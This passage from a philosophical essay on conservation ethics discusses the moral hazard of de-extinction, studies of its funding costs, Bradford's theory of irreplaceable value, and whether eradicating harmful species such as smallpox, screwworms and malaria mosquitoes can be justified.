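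Future people may also want different things, and their preferences are easier to find out. If we keep wild places, they can enjoy them if they care about them more than people do today, or use the land for something else if they care less. Even a welfarist therefore has a reason to keep some areas whose value is still in doubt.

### Whether the prospect of revival weakens conservation

Freezing an animal's cells raises the chance that its species could be brought back after extinction. That is good, but it could also make people more willing to let the species die out. Critics of de-extinction call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance, where insured people may take less care.

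Taking less care to prevent extinction would be reasonable if people could make a copy that recovered everything. The danger is that people will overestimate q or f, or that those who profit from destroying a habitat will leave others to pay for rebuilding it.

There is some reason to expect this. Two days after Colossal announced its first dire wolves, the US Interior Secretary said "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal" while arguing for weaker environmental protections. In *De-extinction narratives can change attitudes on conservation*, the National Association of Science Writers reports on a survey of 52 free web articles about de-extinction, most of which used words such as "resurrect" that make extinction sound reversible. Valdez, Kuzma and colleagues (2019) surveyed experts from several fields, who on the whole thought de-extinction more likely to do harm than good, partly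 because of moral hazard. But the experts' concern about moral hazard is a prediction about how other people will react.

In *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard*, Lean, Latham and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction by asking 363 people in the United States about a building project that would wipe out a species. Some read that a port and highway would destroy the last breeding ponds of the dusky gopher frog. Others read that a desalination plant for an AI server centre would replace the last habitat of the salt marsh harvest mouse. The developers promised either to re-create the species later from stored DNA or to pay for the conservation of other threatened species.

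The promise of revival made no detectable difference to how acceptable people found the extinction. In the frog story, about 37% of those offered revival thought the project's benefits outweighed the extinction, compared with 36% of those offered conservation elsewhere. In the mouse story, the figures were 37% and about 29%, but that difference could be due to chance.

This is only partly reassuring. Everyone in the experiment heard that the developer would make up for the loss somehow, so the comparison couldn't reveal whether both promises made people more willing to accept extinction. It shows that revival was no more tempting than an ordinary offset, but it doesn't show that promising revival was harmless. With about 180 people hearing each kind of promise, the experiment could also have missed a small difference between them.

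Lean and colleagues did find that, among people who had read about revival, 52% of those who thought scientists could re-create the species judged the extinction justified, compared with only 17% of those who doubted it or weren't sure. Perhaps believing in revival makes extinction seem less serious, in which case moral hazard could grow as the technology becomes more convincing. Or perhaps people who already didn't mind the extinction found revival a convenient excuse. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Lean and colleagues suggest that the Interior Secretary may be an example of the second.

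Research on geoengineering, or large-scale technical intervention in the climate, supports a similar conclusion. Most studies have found that hearing about it doesn't make people less willing to cut emissions, and some have found the opposite effect, possibly because such drastic measures make the problem seem more serious. Lean and colleagues conclude that fear of moral hazard is a poor reason to reject de-extinction, but that companies should stop describing edited animals as the extinct species. That advice seems right even if the public is less gullible than critics fear, because a false name encourages people to overestimate f.

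### What revival would cost living species

The prospect of revival could also harm conservation by diverting its funding. Bennett and colleagues (2017) estimated this effect in *Spending limited resources on de-extinction could lead to net biodiversity loss*, using New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales, which have detailed, costed plans for hundreds of threatened species. They chose 11 extinct species from New Zealand and 5 from New South Wales, and assumed that each would need much the same care as a similar living species.

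The researchers also assumed, in favour of revival, that somebody else would pay to produce the animals or plants, and that the cost of measures such as killing rats could be split between the revived species and living species that needed them too. Even so, governments that paid to look after revived species would usually be able to save fewer living ones. Science News' *De-extinction probably isn't worth it* reports that reviving a single species could mean up to 14 living species are not saved. The one possible exception was Forbes' snipe, a small bird from the Chatham Islands, because preparing the islands for it would help many of the other species there.

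Private money gave a better result only if donors wouldn't otherwise have given it to conservation. The money a donor would spend on all five revived species in New South Wales could instead conserve 42 living ones. Hugh Possingham, one of Bennett's co-authors, told the University of Queensland (2017) that the true losses would probably be considerably higher, since the study left out the risk of failure and the cost of establishing viable populations.

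Novak, of the passenger pigeon project, replies in *De-Extinction* that the pessimistic conclusion holds only if governments divert money from living species, and that none has done so. He says that private donors have paid for all the work aimed explicitly at de-extinction, and that most donors to his organisation's revival projects were technology investors whose money was new to conservation. If that is true, de-extinction doesn't prevent the 42 species from being saved, because the donors wouldn't have spent the money on saving them.

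But Novak's reply applies better to creating revived animals than to the decades of care that follow. A donor who enjoys paying for the first passenger pigeon may have little interest in protecting the species once there are a thousand birds. If the donor loses interest, a government would have to fund the care or let the species go extinct again.

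## How much irreplaceability should weigh against other goods

A government that pays to look after a thousand revived pigeons has less to spend on hospitals and living species. If irreplaceable value always took priority, the government would have to keep paying for the pigeons no matter how this affected patients. Bradford doesn't think irreplaceable value has this priority.

### No absolute priority

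Bradford imagines a demon who will destroy *Make a Wish Cottage*, a schlocky painting by Thomas Kinkade, unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life. The diet would reduce your well-being by at least 100 units a day. The painting is irreplaceable, but she thinks you should let the demon destroy it. Over forty years of gruel, you would lose about 1.46 million units. If the painting were worth 5, its irreplaceability would have to make the reason to save it nearly 300,000 times stronger to justify the diet.

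Bradford compares the opposite view with John Stuart Mill's claim that people who know a higher pleasure wouldn't give it up for any quantity of a lower one. The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that it seems quite rational to miss one Jane Austen novel in return for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. Bradford thinks Mill was wrong to rank any amount of higher pleasure above every amount of lower pleasure, but not wrong to distinguish between the two kinds.

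How much value a thing has therefore matters. Monet's *Water Lilies* is as irreplaceable as the Kinkade but much better, and Bradford expects many people to think it worth some loss of well-being, perhaps even the gruel. The strength of the reason to protect something also depends on how many such things are left. In her rough model, that strength is 100 divided by the number left. Losing one of 650 Stradivarius violins then strengthens the reason to protect each of the others by less than 0.001, while losing one of the last two strengthens it by 50.

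Bradford admits that the formula can't be exactly right, since it would give half a violin a score of 200. The scores also add up to 100 whether there are 650 violins or one, so a fire that threatened the whole collection would seem to matter no more than one that threatened the last remaining violin. Callicott's deer example raised the same difficulty. Bradford can avoid it because she counts the amount of value separately, and 650 violins have far more value than one.

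### The last population

Applying this to wildlife requires deciding what to count. Counting individuals gives each of the 77 pupfish in Devils Hole a score of about 1.3, while counting populations gives the cavern and tank populations 50 each. For a beetle with a million members in one wood, counting individuals would give each beetle almost nothing, although a single fire could kill them all. It makes more sense to count whatever one accident could destroy, which usually means populations but, for the northern white rhinoceros, means the two females.

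The model allows some losses but makes each further loss harder to justify. Suppose a rare newt lives in ten ponds, and draining any one of them would bring local farmers a benefit of 15. With ten ponds left, the reason to keep each one has a weight of 10, so the farmers can drain one. The weight is 11.1 with nine ponds left, 12.5 with eight and 14.3 with seven, so they can drain three more. With six left, it is 16.7, which exceeds the benefit, so they should stop.

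This assumes that the two scales are comparable, which Bradford leaves unsettled. It also assumes that six ponds are enough. If one drought could dry out five of them, the planner should count those five as one, and the farmers should have stopped earlier.

### The last smallpox

Harmful species are a harder test. If a long separate evolution makes the pupfish valuable, it would seem to make a parasite valuable too. A defender of irreplaceability could say that the parasite has this value but that the harm to its victims outweighs it. Martin would say that the parasite belongs to no kind that ought to exist. Both answers support killing a parasite inside a child, but only the first gives a reason to keep one in a freezer, where it hurts nobody.

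Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and the only known stocks are in one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying them in June 1999, but it has repeatedly postponed the date.

Those who want to destroy the smallpox stocks fear an escape. In 1978 the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham. In 2014 staff near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room. Supporters of keeping the stocks say researchers need live virus to test drugs and vaccines, in case somebody else has a secret supply.

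Hardly anyone in this dispute argues that the smallpox virus should survive for its own sake. In *The Arrogance of Humanism* (1978), the biologist David Ehrenfeld held that long-standing existence in nature carries a right to go on existing, which is close to a principle that would protect the virus. But if that right were strong, eradicating smallpox would have been a serious wrong rather than one of the best things people have done. The fact that so few people defend the virus for its own sake is some evidence that they don't think age and uniqueness are enough to make something worth preserving. It is weaker evidence about animals, because many biologists don't count a virus as alive.

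The Guinea worm is an animal, and the campaign to eradicate it has met no such hesitation. People catch it from drinking water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. Cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. Eradication would probably make the species extinct, and nobody has planned to preserve a population.

### Screwworms and mosquitoes

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its maggots eat the living flesh. Officials cleared it from the United States, Mexico and Central America by releasing sterile males, whose mates lay eggs that don't hatch. But the fly survived in South America and parts of the Caribbean. In 2023 it began spreading north from Panama, and by late 2024 it was back in Mexico.

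Gene drives might permanently eliminate the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. An animal normally passes a copy of a gene to half its young, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If the drive also makes females sterile, it can spread until the population collapses. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues reported that such a drive had wiped out caged populations of *A. gambiae* within 7 to 11 generations.

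In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (2025), the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues considered the screwworm, the malaria mosquito and invasive rodents. They concluded that deliberately wiping out a species might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

The screwworm is probably the best candidate. It causes terrible suffering, and people have to keep releasing sterile flies for as long as any wild population can spread. North America also went without it for decades with no obvious ecological damage, except perhaps larger deer herds. The fly can also threaten other irreplaceable animals. In 2016 an outbreak in the Florida Keys killed 135 Key deer, a subspecies that lives nowhere else and numbered fewer than a thousand.

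Opponents can reply that clearing the fly from one continent is different from making it extinct. On Bradford's model, the reason to keep a population is weak when there are many and strongest when it is the last. This would support leaving screwworms in a remote place they couldn't spread from, but the recent outbreak suggests that such a place would be hard to find. Opponents also worry that once people accept one deliberate extinction, they will accept others for worse reasons, such as getting rid of a farm pest that only costs money. That is a reason to set a high standard, but eradicating the screwworm could still meet it.

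The case for eradicating *Anopheles gambiae* depends partly on whether malaria can be stopped without doing so. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. The mosquito has several close relatives, and a 2019 review by Tilly Collins and colleagues found no predator that clearly depended on it. Some researchers are developing gene drives that would block the parasite and leave the mosquito alive. If these worked as well as eradication, even a slight reason to keep the mosquito would be enough to favor them. If they took ten years longer, that reason would have to outweigh millions of deaths.

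By the end of 2025 governments had not banned gene drives, and nobody had released an engineered one in the wild. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for caution, case-by-case assessment and, where appropriate, the consent of affected communities. In August 2025 Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research group that had just released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. That October, IUCN members narrowly rejected a moratorium on engineering wild species and adopted a policy of judging each case separately. Consent will be difficult to obtain even if the method works, because mosquitoes cross borders and one country's release could affect neighbours that had not agreed to it.

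### Whether a stored genome is enough

One compromise is to wipe out the harmful species and keep its genome. This is already possible for smallpox, because scientists have published its full sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team reported building a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered by mail. Destroying the last vials of smallpox would therefore lose less than it once would have, but it would also protect people less, since someone could rebuild the virus.

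A genetic sequence is a much poorer record of a fly than of a virus, because nobody can build a fly from its sequence. But researchers have frozen screwworm embryos and later hatched live insects from them. The factory in Panama also breeds millions of screwworms a week on an artificial diet. A small colony could continue the lineage without hurting any animal, and on Bradford's theory it would keep much of whatever irreplaceable value the species has.

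Rolston would object that a fly in a factory is cut off from the way of life that made it what it is. That is a serious objection to captivity in most cases, but this fly's way of life is eating animals alive, which is what people want to stop. Other critics object to the attitude behind deliberate extinction, much as Cohen objected to universal mastery. Keeping the fly in a freezer would not address their objection, and it might make them more worried about moral hazard.

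### The welfare of individual animals

If the suffering that screwworms cause can justify eradicating them, the same reasoning might apply to lions. In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that we have a reason to welcome plant-eaters replacing predators, provided the change wouldn't cause an ecological upheaval that did more harm than it prevented. A conservationist can answer that nobody knows how to meet that condition, because herbivores without predators often multiply until they starve. But better ecological knowledge might weaken this answer. Anyone who would keep lions even if they could be safely replaced has to say that the lions' existence is worth some suffering by their prey.

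The conflict can also be reversed, with people killing common animals to save rare ones. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years because the species is driving the northern spotted owl out of its forests. A barred owl presumably loses as much by dying as a spotted owl does. Defenders of the plan reply that barred owls will remain plentiful, and that no number of them could replace what would be lost with the last spotted owl. Bradford's theory supports that reply but puts no limit on the killing. The number of owls killed and the chance of success both matter. If barred owls return whenever the shooting stops, the killing would have to continue indefinitely, and the case for it would get steadily weaker.

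Revival programmes also harm animals. To produce the cloned Pyrenean ibex, scientists implanted embryos in 57 surrogates. Seven became pregnant, and the one kid that survived to birth had a deformed lung and suffocated. A mammoth project that used elephants as surrogates would put them through pregnancies of nearly two years. Supporters expect failures to become rarer as the methods improve, and point out that later generations could live well. Even if they are right, the first animals don't share those benefits, and the ibex would not have suffered if scientists had left the cells frozen. Rescuing a threatened species is different, because its last members will often suffer if nobody helps them.

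### People who live beside protected nature

The historian Ramachandra Guha made the best-known complaint on behalf of local people in *Radical American Environmentalism and Wilderness Preservation* (1989). India had created tiger reserves by moving villagers off the land, which he called a transfer of resources from the poor to the rich. Those who stay near a reserve may lose crops to elephants or relatives to tigers, while tourists and distant admirers enjoy knowing the animals are there.

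Rolston replied to this kind of objection in *Feeding People versus Saving Nature?* (1996). He pointed out that societies spend money on museums and universities while people go hungry, so few people really believe that feeding people always comes first. He thought that if a society may protect its art even though this leaves less for the hungry, it may sometimes protect tigers too. He added that most hunger results from the unequal distribution of wealth, which ploughing up a reserve won't fix.

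He is right that human needs don't have absolute priority in practice. But a museum's donors give up their own money, whereas villagers evicted for a reserve lose their homes for the sake of other people's values. If the tiger's value is impersonal, as defenders of species usually claim, it gives everyone a reason to protect tigers, and people who live near them have no greater reason than anyone else. The stronger the claim that a species is irreplaceable, the stronger the case for making everyone help pay to protect it. A conservationist who would sacrifice a village's livelihood for tigers but oppose a tax to replace it doesn't value tigers very highly.

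The choice is also less stark than either Guha or Rolston suggests. Yadvendradev Jhala and colleagues (2025), in *Tiger recovery amid people and poverty*, found that the area occupied by India's tigers grew by about 30% in two decades, and that tigers shared much of it with around 60 million people. Tigers did best near well-protected reserves and where people were relatively prosperous, and were often missing from areas with severe poverty or armed conflict. So helping local people may be one of the better ways to conserve tigers, though this is a correlation, and tigers still kill some people.

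### Preserving without producing

On Bradford's theory, irreplaceable value gives us reason to preserve the things that have it, but not to create more of them. An artist who paints a new picture may create something irreplaceable, but Bradford thinks the reason to paint comes from the value of art and creative activity. On her theory, the world isn't better just because it contains more irreplaceable things.

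The reason to protect irreplaceable species is less demanding than it first appears. It isn't a reason to fill empty ponds with new kinds of fish, and it supports reviving a species much less than saving one. Mostly it is a reason for restraint, which people can show towards millions of species at once, including undiscovered ones. A company can leave a forest standing without knowing which beetles live there, whereas it would need to know about a beetle species to breed it.

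Restraint still requires sacrifice, as Guha's villagers knew, and it isn't always enough. If the managers at Devils Hole had left the pupfish alone after the earthquakes, the last wild ones might have died. Preserving them took years of captive breeding. A reason to preserve something can therefore require a great deal of work, but here the work is for the sake of fish that already have a history.
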